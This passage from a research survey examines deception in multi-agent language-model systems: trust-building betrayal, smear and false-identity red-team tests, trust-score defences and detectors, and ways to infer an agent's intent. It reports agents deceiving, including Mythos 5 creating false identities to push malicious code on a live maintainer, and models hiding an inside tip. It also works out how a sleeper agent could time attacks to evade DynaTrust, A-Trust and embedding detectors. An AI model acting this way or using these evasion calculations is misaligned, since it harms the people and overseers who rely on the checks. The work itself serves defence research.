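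The agent asking for information didn't have to earn any trust. It followed a role, which in some scenarios included a list of secrets to find out, and the set-up didn't require it to model the other agent's beliefs. The experiment therefore covers only the second half of a betrayal, when the attacker exploits trust it already has. In Abedini and colleagues' experiment, the attacker does have to earn trust, but the agents have no secrets to give away.

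Agents disclosed too much in 20% of cases when the request was openly malicious, such as an attempt to impersonate someone, and in 41% of cases when it was urgent or unexpected. This suggests an adversary would do better by posing as a colleague in a hurry than by making a demand that looks like an attack.

Xu and colleagues tested two defences at the highest level of trust. Splitting the sensitive information among several agents reduced Llama-3-8B's exposure rate from 71% to 38%, and adding a guardian agent that checks replies before they go out reduced it to 36%. The same defences reduced DeepSeek's rate from 50% to 39% and 40%, respectively. At the lowest level of trust, splitting the information raised the rate from 5% to 15% for Llama-3-8B and from 12% to 21% for DeepSeek. They attribute this increase to the extra messages, which their strict measure counts as slight exposure.

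### Misleading an adversary by modelling its beliefs

The clearest evidence that a language model can mislead another agent by modelling its beliefs comes from *Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026). In the study's conversations, an attacker tries to find out something private, such as where in a company a woman called Diana works. The defender knows the answer and tries to send the attacker away satisfied with a wrong one.

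Both sides know the company's structure of divisions, departments and teams. Diana works in the Escalation team of the Support department, in the Operations division. In the harder cases, the attacker already knows part of this, for instance that she is in Operations, but the defender doesn't know what the attacker knows. The attacker catches the lie if the defender names another division, but may believe that she works in Logistics, a department that fits what the attacker knows. The defender therefore has to find out what the attacker believes before deciding what to make up.

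The attacker keeps a trust score for the defender. The score starts at 5, falls when the defender contradicts itself or evades a question, and can rise when the defender correctly answers a question whose answer the attacker already knew. The attacker ends the conversation if the score reaches zero. The defender succeeds only if the attacker leaves convinced, holds a false belief and has learned no new facts.

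The table shows how often each kind of defender succeeded. The first six defenders are versions of Qwen3-14B, a small model, and the attacker was always Gemini 3 Flash.

| Defender | Attacker has prior knowledge | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Lies without modelling beliefs | 4.2% | 37.3% |
| Has instructions to model beliefs | 13.2% | 36.0% |
| Trained to fool the attacker | 34.4% | 46.7% |
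| Trained to estimate what the attacker knows | 40.6% | 43.6% |
| Trained to do both | 42.4% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.4, with instructions to model beliefs | 26.7% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with instructions to model beliefs | 34.4% | 57.8% |

When the attacker had some prior knowledge, a defender told to model its beliefs fooled it three times as often as one that simply lied, but over all cases the two succeeded about equally often. The attacker had prior knowledge in about two-thirds of the cases, so when it knew nothing, the simple liar must have succeeded nearly every time, while the belief-modelling defender succeeded a little over three-quarters of the time. Almost any lie would work on an attacker that couldn't check anything, and modelling its beliefs seems to have made the defender less successful.

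Training made a larger difference. Xiao and colleagues rewarded one version of the model only for correctly estimating what the attacker knew at the start, and its success in the hard cases rose from 13.2% to 40.6%. Because the reward did not depend on fooling the attacker, this is better evidence that belief modelling matters than the simple liar's low success. The trained defenders learned to ask questions that revealed what the attacker knew and to notice when the attacker was losing trust in them. Without this training, even Gemini 3 Pro correctly identified the attacker's prior knowledge in less than half of its conversations.

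An attacker can make itself harder to model by pretending to know things it doesn't. When Xiao and colleagues introduced such an attacker, Gemini 3 Pro's success rate in the hard cases fell from 34.4% to 20.8%. The success rate of the Qwen model trained on both rewards fell less, from 42.4% to 34.4%, although its training had included no such attacker.

No study in this section compares a belief-modelling attacker with a scripted one against the same trust score. This experiment comes closest, because it compares a deceiver that models beliefs with one that doesn't, using the same language model and the same opponent. But it tests something narrower than managing a reputation. The conversations averaged only about three to five turns, no record carried over between them, and the false belief was about Diana's job, not the deceiver's motives. The defender could also assume from the start that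 it was talking to an adversary. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that others could reverse the roles in similar training to make better attackers.

### A platform with votes and reputations

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on something closer to a real reputation system. More than 100 agents, each acting for a person, ran continuously on an internal platform, where they posted in a forum, messaged each other and traded. They could vote posts up or down, and an agent with a low score lost access to some tools. The agents had been interacting with each other for weeks before the tests.

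In one test, an attacker called Alice got an agent called Bob to post a false warning that a third agent, Charlie, was behaving suspiciously. She then nudged a few other agents to vote for the post and add supporting comments. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents, of which Bob wrote 108. Some agents invented evidence, such as claiming that Charlie had been probing for access permissions. One agent called the thread a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes. Microsoft Research notes that nothing in the activity led back to Alice, who had damaged Charlie's reputation without risking her own.

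Another test used three false identities with official-sounding names. All three contacted the same agent about an audit that didn't exist, and each named the other two as colleagues who could confirm it, so an agent that tried to check the story was asking the attacker. One victim named five agents it had been writing to and summarised the conversations. Others refused, and one of them said that several senders backing each other up didn't prove their authority.

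An attacker can also hide behind an honest agent. In a third test, Alice told Charlie that it was Bob's "onboarding buddy" and asked it to find out about Bob's set-up. Charlie wrote its own friendly questionnaire, and over five messages Bob gave it private details about the person Bob worked for, including a medical schedule and an emergency contact. Charlie passed them on to Alice. Because Bob had dealt only with Charlie, Bob's experience would presumably have lowered Charlie's trust score instead of Alice's.

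The attack with the false identities works only on an agent that tries to check, so the testers had evidently predicted how a cautious agent would react. The false identities could then follow a plan based on that prediction. An attack can therefore depend on a good model of its victims even if the agents that carry it out don't model anyone.

The success rate of such attacks is hard to estimate from these tests. Microsoft Research reports that many agents gave in to the false identities, but not what proportion, and it describes only one smear campaign. We also don't know how many of the 299 comments would have appeared if Alice had let Bob's post stand by itself, so we can't tell how much the voting contributed.

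### An agent that invented supporters

In all of these cases, people chose to include deception. In July 2026, agents deceived real people without being asked, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether they could solve cybersecurity challenges. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which was running without some of its usual safeguards against misuse.

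In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to solve the challenge by getting malicious code into an open-source project. It created false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer noticed what the code did and rejected it.

Like the pressure on Collin, the agent's method was one that a belief-modelling adversary would use, but that doesn't show that the agent had modelled the maintainer. It may have copied a method that people have often described, especially in accounts of the XZ Utils attack. AISI's technical paper, which the blogger Simon Willison quotes, says that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If the agent believed the maintainer was part of the exercise, it had a false picture of the person it was trying to persuade.

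The agent also had no time to build up anything like the two years of useful work that had made Jia Tan so hard to refuse, since AISI dates all the activity to the four days from 25 to 28 July. It put pressure on someone who had no particular reason to trust it, so its failure is weak evidence of how a maintainer would respond to an agent that had earned trust first.

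## Why defences against fixed misbehaviour fail

Mythos 5 tried to pressure the maintainer, who stopped the attack by noticing what the code did. Many automated defences also try to recognise harmful messages, while others judge an agent by its record. Both methods can work well against a malicious agent whose behaviour is fixed, but they rely on assumptions that an adversary can break if it models other agents' beliefs.

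### Five assumptions

The plain beta score works only if past conduct predicts future conduct. A belief-modelling adversary behaves well to earn trust, so its good record is poor evidence of what it will do once others rely on it.

A forgetting factor allows for agents whose behaviour changes, but it assumes that their score doesn't cause the change. The agent described earlier, which betrays once its beta score passes 0.9, breaks this assumption because it turns harmful when its score is highest.

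Weighting feedback by the value of each deal, as Jøsang and Ismail's system allows, prevents an agent from making up for a large betrayal with a few small favours. The weighting works only if observers learn the outcome promptly and know what was at stake. Suppose an agent makes a firm's nightly backups and leaves the files empty. Nobody finds out until the firm needs to restore something, so the agent's record could improve every night for a year. An adversary can also look for requests that others wrongly consider trivial. A colleague's holiday dates seem harmless, but they tell the adversary when nobody will be checking the accounts.

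Pooling reports or votes helps most if witnesses make their mistakes independently. If each of five witnesses independently has a 20% chance of missing a harmful act, a majority vote misses it about 6% of the time. If all five run on the same language model and make identical mistakes, the vote misses it 20% of the time. An adversary that can predict which acts fool that model will choose one of them, and all five witnesses will miss it.

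Many defences for language-model agents also assume that harmful messages look different from harmless ones. An adversary that knows what the other agents consider normal can write harmful messages that look the same as harmless ones, such as a report with a false stock figure in place of the true one.

### A-Trust

He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, developed A-Trust, which judges messages by the attention weights a language model calculates as it reads them. These weights determine how much each part of the text influences what the model computes next. The model has many components called attention heads, each of which calculates its own set of weights. He, Dai and colleagues found that the weights distinguish sound messages from unsound ones better than asking a language model to rate the messages.

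The system checks messages for six faults, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation: factual error, faulty logic, irrelevance, bias, lack of clarity and poor writing. He et al. assembled more than 20,000 example messages, with exactly one fault in each untrustworthy message. For each fault, they trained a simple statistical classifier that uses the attention weights to estimate how likely a message is to have it. The system blocks a message if any of the six estimates exceeds its threshold.

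Factual errors were the hardest to recognise. The threshold that caught 91% of them also flagged 33% of the messages that had no factual error. The system therefore has another language model check the message with Google Search when the estimate for factual error is uncertain.

In tests with four published attacks, A-Trust caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages, depending on the task, the attack and how the agents were connected. It wrongly flagged 7% to 10% of messages in groups that were answering correctly. One attack tries to make the group refuse its task. In a fully connected group answering physics questions, A-Trust cut this attack's success rate from 94.6% to 23.5%.

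The system also removes an agent if it has flagged more than 80% of that agent's messages over the last 20 queries. In the tests, this rule removed every malicious agent and no honest ones.

### Would A-Trust expose a camouflaged agent?

In an appendix, He and colleagues argue that if an attacker behaves well at first to build trust, the records will still expose it once it deviates, even if it misbehaves only briefly. They cite the test in which the rule removed every malicious agent, but that test used the same four attacks, and none of the attackers built up trust first. Their argument is therefore untested, and a footnote leaves new attacks on the system for future work.

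The removal rule is another reason for doubt. If an agent sends one message per query, the system removes it only after flagging at least 17 of its last 20 messages. If there are no false alarms, an agent that behaves well for 20 queries and then becomes harmful could send 16 harmful messages before it risked removal. An agent that alternated harmless and harmful messages would stay well below the limit indefinitely, even if A-Trust recognised every harmful one.

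The filter would still block most of such an agent's harmful messages, so the protection depends on A-Trust detecting each harmful message. The records don't compensate when the filter misses one, because they count that message as good.

Suppose a supplier's agent tells a buyer that a part will take six weeks to arrive when it is already in stock. The message is relevant, clear, logical and well written, and its only fault is that it is false. Google Search can't show what is in a private warehouse. The language model whose attention weights A-Trust uses has no access to that information either, so it is hard to see how those weights would reveal the lie.

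### DynaTrust

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence against camouflaged attackers called *sleeper agents*, which behave well and accumulate trust until a trigger appears, such as a particular kind of request. A small language model screens every instruction that one agent sends another, and lets through those that are clearly harmless. A jury of other agents votes on the rest. The system picks jurors with relevant expertise and good trust scores, and weights each vote by the juror's trust score multiplied by its stated confidence.

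The verdict then changes the sender's trust score, which is a modified beta score:

trust = α / (α + β)

A safe verdict adds ω to α, and an unsafe one adds ω × Ψ to β. The system sets ω higher for critical tasks. Ψ is a penalty factor much greater than 1, so an agent loses trust faster than it gains it. If an agent's score falls below 0.3, the system cuts off the agent and replaces it with a copy that has the same role but none of its memories.

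Li and colleagues tested this on groups of programming agents, using four software frameworks and five language models. They gave the agents five ordinary programming tasks for every attack. The table shows averages over all 20 combinations of framework and model.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolates an agent after one failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
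| DynaTrust without trust history | 80.2% | – | 6.6% |
| Full DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

An earlier defence, AgentShield, blocked 48.7% of attacks. DynaTrust blocked almost as many attacks as the strict policy that isolates an agent after one failed check, and interfered far less with honest work. The trust history added 12 percentage points to the share of attacks blocked and cut false alarms by two-thirds. But the rest of the system blocked about 80% of attacks without it, so most of the protection came from recognising individual messages as harmful. This was probably easier than it would be in practice, because Li and colleagues based the attacks on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that would stand out in a programming project.

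In a 100-turn case study with 20 attacks, the system didn't isolate the sleeper agent until turn 69, when its trust score fell to 0.226. Li and colleagues regard this delay as an advantage, because the system doesn't expel an agent for occasional failures.

Each of these sleeper agents attacks when its preset trigger appears, whether its score is high or low. The triggers appear at random among the ordinary tasks, so the agents don't wait until others trust them, despite their name.

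### An agent that watches its score

We can work out what would change if the agent timed its attacks by its own trust score. DynaTrust starts every agent with a score of 1, which corresponds to α = 1 and β = 0. Suppose that all tasks count equally and that the penalty Ψ is 10. After g safe verdicts and b unsafe ones, the agent's score is

(1 + g) / (1 + g + 10b)

This stays at 0.3 or above as long as 1 + g is at least about 4.3b. The agent can therefore keep receiving one unsafe verdict for every four or five safe ones without being isolated. For a penalty of Ψ, it needs about 0.43 × Ψ safe verdicts per unsafe one. This ratio doesn't grow from one attempt to the next, so the agent can use the same cycle as Salehi-Abari and White's con-man.

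Raising the penalty also hurts honest agents, because they receive unsafe verdicts too. If 2.2% of an honest agent's acts trigger false alarms, it gets one unsafe verdict for about every 44 safe ones. With a penalty above roughly 104, the system would eventually isolate that agent. Any penalty low enough to avoid this also lets a hostile agent receive one unsafe verdict in every 45 without being isolated.

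DynaTrust blocks what it judges unsafe, so an attack succeeds when the screening model or the jury mistakes it for a harmless instruction. The agent's trust score then goes up. If each attempt has a 92.4% chance of failing, an agent that makes nine attempts has a slightly better than even chance that at least one will succeed. With a penalty of 10, it needs 38 harmless acts to survive nine failures, which makes fewer than 50 acts in total. An agent that could predict the jury's judgement would need fewer attempts.

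Giving critical tasks more weight increases the penalty for a failed attack on one of them. It also lets an agent build trust faster by doing critical work honestly. The agent could then attack through a task the system classifies as routine.

Replacing an isolated agent with a copy makes sense if someone has corrupted the agent's memory. But if its owner or underlying model is hostile, the replacement gives the adversary a new identity, like the new accounts that cheats used profitably in Kerr and Cohen's market. In the case study, the replacement's trust score reached about 0.95 within three turns.

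Li and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinated group of malicious agents could dominate a jury. A jury works only if most jurors are honest. Byzantine fault tolerance, a family of methods for reaching agreement when some members may lie, also works only if the number of dishonest members stays within a limit.

### G-Safeguard and BlindGuard

Some detectors compare the agents in a group with one another during a discussion instead of keeping a long-term trust score. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents the group as a network of agents linked by the messages they send. A language model turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A graph neural network, a model that learns from connected data, then combines each agent's embedding with its neighbours' and estimates how likely it is that someone has attacked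 or corrupted the agent. The system cuts the suspects' outgoing connections in the next round.

G-Safeguard learns from simulated discussions in which every attacker is labelled. Some attackers are told to spread misinformation, some receive harmful instructions through their tools, and others have false information in their memory.

The detector learned from discussions between agents running on GPT-4o-mini, but it also worked with other language models, and a version trained on groups of eight agents worked on groups of up to 80. In one test, agents running on DeepSeek-V3 answered common-sense questions in a network with one agent at the centre, and G-Safeguard reduced the share of agents giving wrong answers after three rounds from 74% to 29%. But with Claude 3.5 Haiku, attacks through tools succeeded more often with the detector than without it in all four kinds of network.

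In *G-Safeguard*, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents have already fallen for an attack by the time the detector finds the attacker. The detector also learns from labelled examples, so it can do much worse on kinds of attack it wasn't trained on. In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how well it ranked attackers above honest agents, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It scored between 94 and 96 on attacks through memory, but only between 60 and 64 on the same attacks when it had been trained on misleading instructions instead. Even with that training, it reduced the attack's success in one kind of network from 27% to 11%.

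Miao and colleagues' own detector, BlindGuard, learns only from normal discussions. It creates artificial attackers by adding random noise to the embeddings of ordinary messages, and learns to tell these from the originals. In use, it gives the highest suspicion scores to the agents that differ most from the rest. On the memory attacks that G-Safeguard hadn't trained on, BlindGuard scored between 73 and 79.

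BlindGuard therefore copes better with unfamiliar attacks, as long as they make an agent unusual. An adversary that imitates the other agents would resemble BlindGuard's normal examples more than its noisy ones, so BlindGuard could miss it. BlindGuard could also mistake an honest agent for an attacker, since the only honest agent in a misled group may differ most from the others.

The tests also made detection easier because each group contained exactly three attackers and the detector flagged the three agents with the highest scores. An attacker that knew this could escape by seeming less unusual than three honest agents. In a group without attackers, the same rule would cut off three honest members.

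### Attackers that blend in

In *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) tested attackers that try to resemble honest agents. They argue that earlier tests used attackers whose pushy style set them apart from agents exchanging short, factual statements. A detector trained on such attackers can separate them perfectly from honest agents without learning exactly what honest messages look like.

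They also prove that this leaves room for an attacker. Suppose a detector accepts any message with a score of at least 0, and gives every honest message at least γ. If the score can change by at most L per unit of distance between embeddings, the detector must accept everything within γ/L of an honest message. With γ = 2 and L = 4, that distance is half a unit. Training on very distinctive attackers tends to produce a large γ, which gives later attackers more room.

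Zhang and colleagues then tried three less obvious attacks. In the first, the attacker shifts its position gradually from round to round. In the second, it includes a small harmful part in each otherwise ordinary message. In the third, it stirs up disagreement among the honest agents, so that their messages vary more and its own stand out less.

They tested G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN, a similar detector that also tracks how a discussion changes over time. They did not test BlindGuard, but point out that it relies on the same assumption. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions that groups of Llama-3.1-8B agents answered correctly. Without an attacker, the groups got between 65% and 68% right.

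| Defence | Obvious attack | Gradual shift | Mostly ordinary messages | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 36.6 | 39.6 | 40.2 |
| G-Safeguard | 42.4 | 43.4 | 30.2 | 44.2 |
| GUARDIAN | 34.2 | 32.6 | 30.2 | 35.0 |
| Confidence scores | 62.4 | 62.8 | 48.6 | 46.8 |

G-Safeguard roughly doubled accuracy under the obvious attack, but averaged over the other three attacks, accuracy was 39.3% with G-Safeguard and 38.8% with no defence. GUARDIAN made the group less accurate under all three. Zhang and colleagues explain that a detector may cut off honest agents when it can't tell them from the attacker.

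With the same language model, G-Safeguard raised average accuracy under the less obvious attacks from 58.6% to 66.7% on school mathematics problems, but lowered it from 38.3% to 23.3% on a set of harder reasoning tasks.

The last row of the table shows Zhang and colleagues' own defence, which estimates how certain the language model was of each word it wrote and blocks or discounts uncertain messages. This worked better than either detector, though less well in later rounds, after honest agents had begun to repeat the attacker's claims. But the less obvious attacks were designed to defeat embeddings, not confidence scores. A fairer test would use an attacker that also wrote its false messages with high confidence, and this defence might then look weaker too.

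### Testing against attackers that respond

All these defences did well against attackers that ignored them, but such tests can't show how a defence performs against an attacker that responds to it. The difference can be large. For example, Abedini and colleagues' warm-up questions backfired against an attacker that answered them honestly.

Security researchers call a test adaptive if the attacker knows the defence and tries to get around it. An adaptive test of A-Trust could include an agent that mixes harmful messages with enough harmless ones to avoid removal. In a test of DynaTrust, the agent could see or estimate its trust score and choose when to attack. Measuring the total damage an agent does before its removal would also help, because a system that blocks 92% of attacks may still let through the most damaging one.

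Some later studies reuse earlier test conditions to make comparisons fair. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) follows the settings used for G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, including the rule that flags the top three agents. *SAIGuard* (2026) uses both detectors as baselines. A new method can beat the old ones on such a benchmark by recognising the same fixed attackers more accurately.

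Passing an adaptive test wouldn't prove a defence is secure either, because a cleverer attacker might still get past it. But the designer would at least know which of the attacker's responses the defence had withstood.

### What these defences still achieve

Gradual trust limits how fast an agent can do harm. In the DynaTrust example, with a penalty of 10, an agent needed 38 harmless acts to survive nine failed attempts. With a penalty of 100, it would need 385. Slowing the agent helps most when harm comes in many small pieces, and much less when the attacker needs only one success.

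A detector can be useful even when attackers know how to avoid it, because blending in may reduce their influence. In Zhang and colleagues' multiple-choice test, an obvious attack could lower accuracy to 21.4% when there was no defence. With G-Safeguard in place, the most damaging of the four attacks lowered it only to 30.2%, although an attacker that avoided the obvious approach could do more damage than one that didn't.

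He and colleagues argue that attackers are unlikely to have access to A-Trust's scores, which they would need to refine their messages by trial and error. Secrecy probably does help. An agent that doesn't know whether DynaTrust's penalty is 10 or 100 has to assume it is 100, so it can risk only a tenth as many failed attempts as it could if it knew the penalty was 10. But an attacker may not need access to the running system. He and colleagues published their code and data, and A-Trust's attention weights come from a freely available language model, so an attacker could practise on its own copy. The operator's thresholds might differ, but messages that easily passed the copy would probably pass the original too.

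Real attackers may also keep using simple methods, since these take less effort and often work. In *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested G-Safeguard and BlindGuard against fixed attacks in a simulated film recommender with 100 user agents. Both detectors reduced the spread of planted content among the users' agents, although neither was designed for that kind of system. An operator that mostly faces attackers like these would therefore benefit from such a detector. How long that remains true depends partly on how hard it is for attackers to adapt, and language models that can read a published defence and write messages to evade it are likely to make adapting easier.

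## What a detector of intent would need to observe

An honest seller and one that plans to defraud its customers later can give exactly the same service today. Filters that react to odd or harmful messages can't distinguish them, because neither seller has sent such a message yet. Intent-aware detection instead considers the purpose of an agent's behavior. This requires a definition of intention that applies to software, and evidence that an adversary can't produce simply by behaving well.

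### When an agent intends an outcome

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) say, roughly, that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. In a later version, from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were that action also certain to cause the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, because she would not bother if they were sure to grow anyway.

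Suppose shipping an order costs a seller 3, and the buyer's trust is worth 10 to the seller. If the buyer trusts the seller only when it ships, shipping is worth 7 and not shipping is worth 0. If the buyer trusted the seller either way, not shipping would be worth 10, so the seller ships in order to be trusted.

Another seller also values the buyer's satisfaction, at 5. For this seller, shipping is worth 12. Not shipping would be worth 10 if trust were certain and 5 if the buyer's satisfaction were certain, so guaranteeing only one of them would still leave a reason to ship. If both were certain, not shipping would be worth 15. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the seller intends both, because they are the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would remove its reason to ship. Requiring the smallest set excludes side effects. In one of their examples, a woman gives to charity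 to help people, look good and save tax. She also ends up on a newsletter's mailing list, which she didn't intend.

Necessary steps towards a goal count as intended too, so an adversary that wants to betray someone also intends to be trusted first. Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Both papers discuss Louis, who is on his way to kill his uncle when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian. The pedestrian turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but didn't intend to kill him that way.

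*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes an earlier account by Ward and others that requires this kind of intention for deception, so misleading someone by accident doesn't count. *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its effects instead. A signal is deceptive if it systematically creates false beliefs that lead the receiver to act in the sender's favour. Effects are easier to measure than intention, but an observer has to wait until the receiver acts on the false belief, and by then a patient adversary may have carried out the only betrayal it needs.

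### Intent, harm, anomaly and error

An agent can cause harm knowingly without intending it in this sense. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have lit it even if her car had been somewhere else. Similarly, a seller that takes the money and ships nothing may not intend the buyer's loss, since it would do the same even if somebody else sent the buyer the goods. A detector of intent to harm might therefore miss such a seller. It makes more sense to look for agents that want trust because it makes a betrayal possible.

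Whether an agent counts as intending an outcome can also depend on how the designer describes the situation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will hit a man and stop. Whoever diverts it intends only the collision if the designer models the collision and the man's death as separate events, but also intends the death if the designer models them as one event.

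Unusual conduct is also a poor guide to intent, as the attackers that blended in showed.

False statements can come from error or chance. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. The system will trade and deny it a quarter of the time, although no part of the system selects the denial for its effect on anyone.

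Language models can behave a little like this, because they usually pick each word by a weighted random draw. Shkolnikov gave two models, Gemma and Qwen, factual records and asked yes-or-no questions about them. In most cases the sampling settings ruled out the false answer. In the rest, about one answer in five was false, sometimes even though the model had assigned the true answer a higher probability.

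### Why a good record doesn't settle the question

After each new piece of evidence, Bayes' rule changes the odds that an agent is an adversary and not an honest agent:

new odds = old odds × P(record | adversary) / P(record | honest)

If mimicry is perfect, an adversary is as likely as an honest agent to produce any given record before the betrayal. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the record doesn't change the odds that the agent is an adversary. Suppose one agent in a hundred is an adversary and the rest are honest. After 10,000 good acts, an agent's beta score is 0.9999, but the probability that it is an adversary is still 1%.

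A good record can make an observer slightly more suspicious of an agent. Suppose 89% of agents are honest and never fail, 10% are unreliable and fail one time in ten, and 1% are adversaries that act flawlessly while they build trust. An agent with fifty flawless acts is almost certainly not one of the unreliable ones, so the probability that it is an adversary rises from 1% to 1.1%.

To mimic honest agents perfectly, an adversary must also copy their mistakes. If honest agents fail 2% of the time and the adversary never does, the adversary is about 7.5 times as likely as an honest agent to produce a hundred flawless acts. After seeing such a record, a detector that began with a 1% suspicion of the agent should raise it to about 7%. An adversary that understood this would occasionally fail on purpose.

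The argument holds only for what the observer can see, and only while the two kinds of agent would act alike. If an adversary would take a payment of 100 half the time, each one an agent leaves alone halves the odds that the agent is an adversary. But an adversary waiting for a payment of 1,000 would leave the 100 alone too.

Ward and colleagues describe a similar problem with programs trained to play CoinRun, a video game whose goal is to collect a coin. One program was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end, and another on levels where it could be anywhere. Both would collect a coin placed at the far end, so no number of those levels would have revealed whether either program was trying to get it. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the first program, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end, which showed that it had never been trying to get it.

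Inferring an agent's goals from how likely its actions would be under each goal does not solve this problem, because the deceiver in Alon and colleagues' ultimatum game exploited that kind of inference. Further evidence has to come from something the adversary hasn't copied or would lose too much by copying.

### What the agent knew

An agent can't deliberately exploit trust it doesn't know it has, so a record of the scores, messages and reports it read before acting would help a detector judge its intent. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) adds that a deceiver must privately hold an accurate belief while giving someone else a false one. An agent that passes on a false stock figure it believes to be true is not deceiving anyone.

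Shkolnikov tested whether a model's answers depended on what the recipient knew. The model played a trading agent that had used an inside tip and then had to tell its manager, Amy, whether it had received non-public information. In some versions of the story, Amy already knew about the tip. The preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when she didn't know about it than when she did, even though concealment brought no extra profit.

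This effect depended heavily on how the questions were worded. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the questions were framed positively, but only 8 and 1 when they were framed negatively. A tester who tried only the negative wording on Qwen could easily have missed it.

Honest agents also adapt to what others know, as a teacher does when she skips what the class has already learned. And an adversary that models beliefs may know that a partner trusts it even if the logs don't show it looking this up, because it can infer that trust.

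### One record across partners and stakes

Suppose ten firms each deal with an agent 50 times, and one of the 50 deals is large. The agent is honest in all the small deals but cheats in eight of the ten large ones. Each cheated firm sees only one bad act in 50 deals, so it still gives the agent a beta score of 0.96.

Pooling the firms' experience isn't enough to expose the pattern, because the agent's pooled score is 0.98. Someone also has to separate the deals by size. This shows that the agent committed no bad acts in the 490 small deals and eight in the ten large ones, so its score for large deals is 0.25.

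This pattern suggests that the agent chooses when to cheat, but large jobs may just be harder. An agent's behavior can also vary widely between situations without a long-term plan. In *When Agents Lie*, Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its promises in one game and 62% of them in another.

### Efforts to learn who trusts whom

An adversary may need to find out who reads whose reports, who vouches for whom, and who would notice a missing payment. If an agent asks about these things when its task doesn't require it to, and then approaches the most trusting partner, that is a reason to suspect it.

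A newcomer has to ask many of the same questions as an attacker to do its job. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, the agents that learned to draw out what others knew were defenders protecting a secret. An attacker can also get an honest agent to ask the questions, as happened on Microsoft's test platform, where a log of questions would have pointed to the honest agent.

### Who gains

An agent naturally comes under suspicion when false statements keep benefiting it. Shkolnikov suggests comparing a trader's denials of trades it made, which let it keep its profit, with its confessions to trades it never made, which gain it nothing. A model that is merely inaccurate should make both mistakes, so if a model makes only the profitable one, the profit may be part of the reason.

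Evidence of who benefits is of little use before a betrayal, since building trust usually costs an adversary money. It can also implicate bystanders. If someone slanders a seller, all the seller's competitors benefit, including those that had no part in the slander.

An agent may not be pursuing the visible payoff. When Shkolnikov told the models to maximise returns, their preference for concealing the tip rose by 3 points for Gemma and 4 for Qwen, even in cases where concealing it would lose the profit. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because checks on whether the models had taken in the payoffs fell below standard.

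### Reasoning text and activations

Language models can write out their reasoning before they act, which sometimes reveals a plan. *When Agents Lie* compared agents' private plans with their public promises and their actions. In the games where agents broke the most promises, they had written more than 90% of those breaches into their private plans beforehand. The share was only 4.5% for GPT-5.2 in a game where one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses.

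A plan to break a promise isn't necessarily hostile. In one study's game about splitting a restaurant bill, agents running on Llama 4 Maverick kept announcing that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left everybody better off. The study also warns that a private plan is itself text the model generated, and may not reflect the computation that produced the action.

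Explanations given afterwards are weaker evidence of intent. Shkolnikov told models to choose secretly among ten options and to reply only "DONE". When the models were later asked what they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten options. Every run had been identical up to that question, so no particular choice could have existed beforehand. When the prompt had instead assigned the models an option, they gave it about 99.9% of the probability, which shows that they could report a secret choice if there was one. An agent that has to explain a betrayal may likewise come up with a plausible reason that played no part in it.

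A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, might reveal something that its writing doesn't, but they are hard to interpret as beliefs or intentions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context easily alters what a model seems to believe, and that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Activations that suggest deceit may therefore belong to a character the model is playing, although the model can still steal from other agents while playing it.

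The source of a deceptive tactic matters for deciding how to respond. In Shkolnikov's trading story, spelling out a deceptive tactic raised the preference for concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, compared with giving the models only a goal and a motive to conceal. If the tactic came from the owner's instructions, replacing the agent with a copy, as DynaTrust does, would achieve nothing.

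### Varying the trust score

An observer can create a situation that reveals an agent's intentions rather than wait for one. Ward and colleagues infer whether an agent intends an outcome by making that outcome certain and checking whether the agent's behavior changes. When they told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana", it began hinting at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user mentioned an apple instead. This test doesn't require access to the agent's beliefs or goals, but it matches the original definition of intent only if the agent always makes the best choice for itself and changes course only when it gains by doing so.

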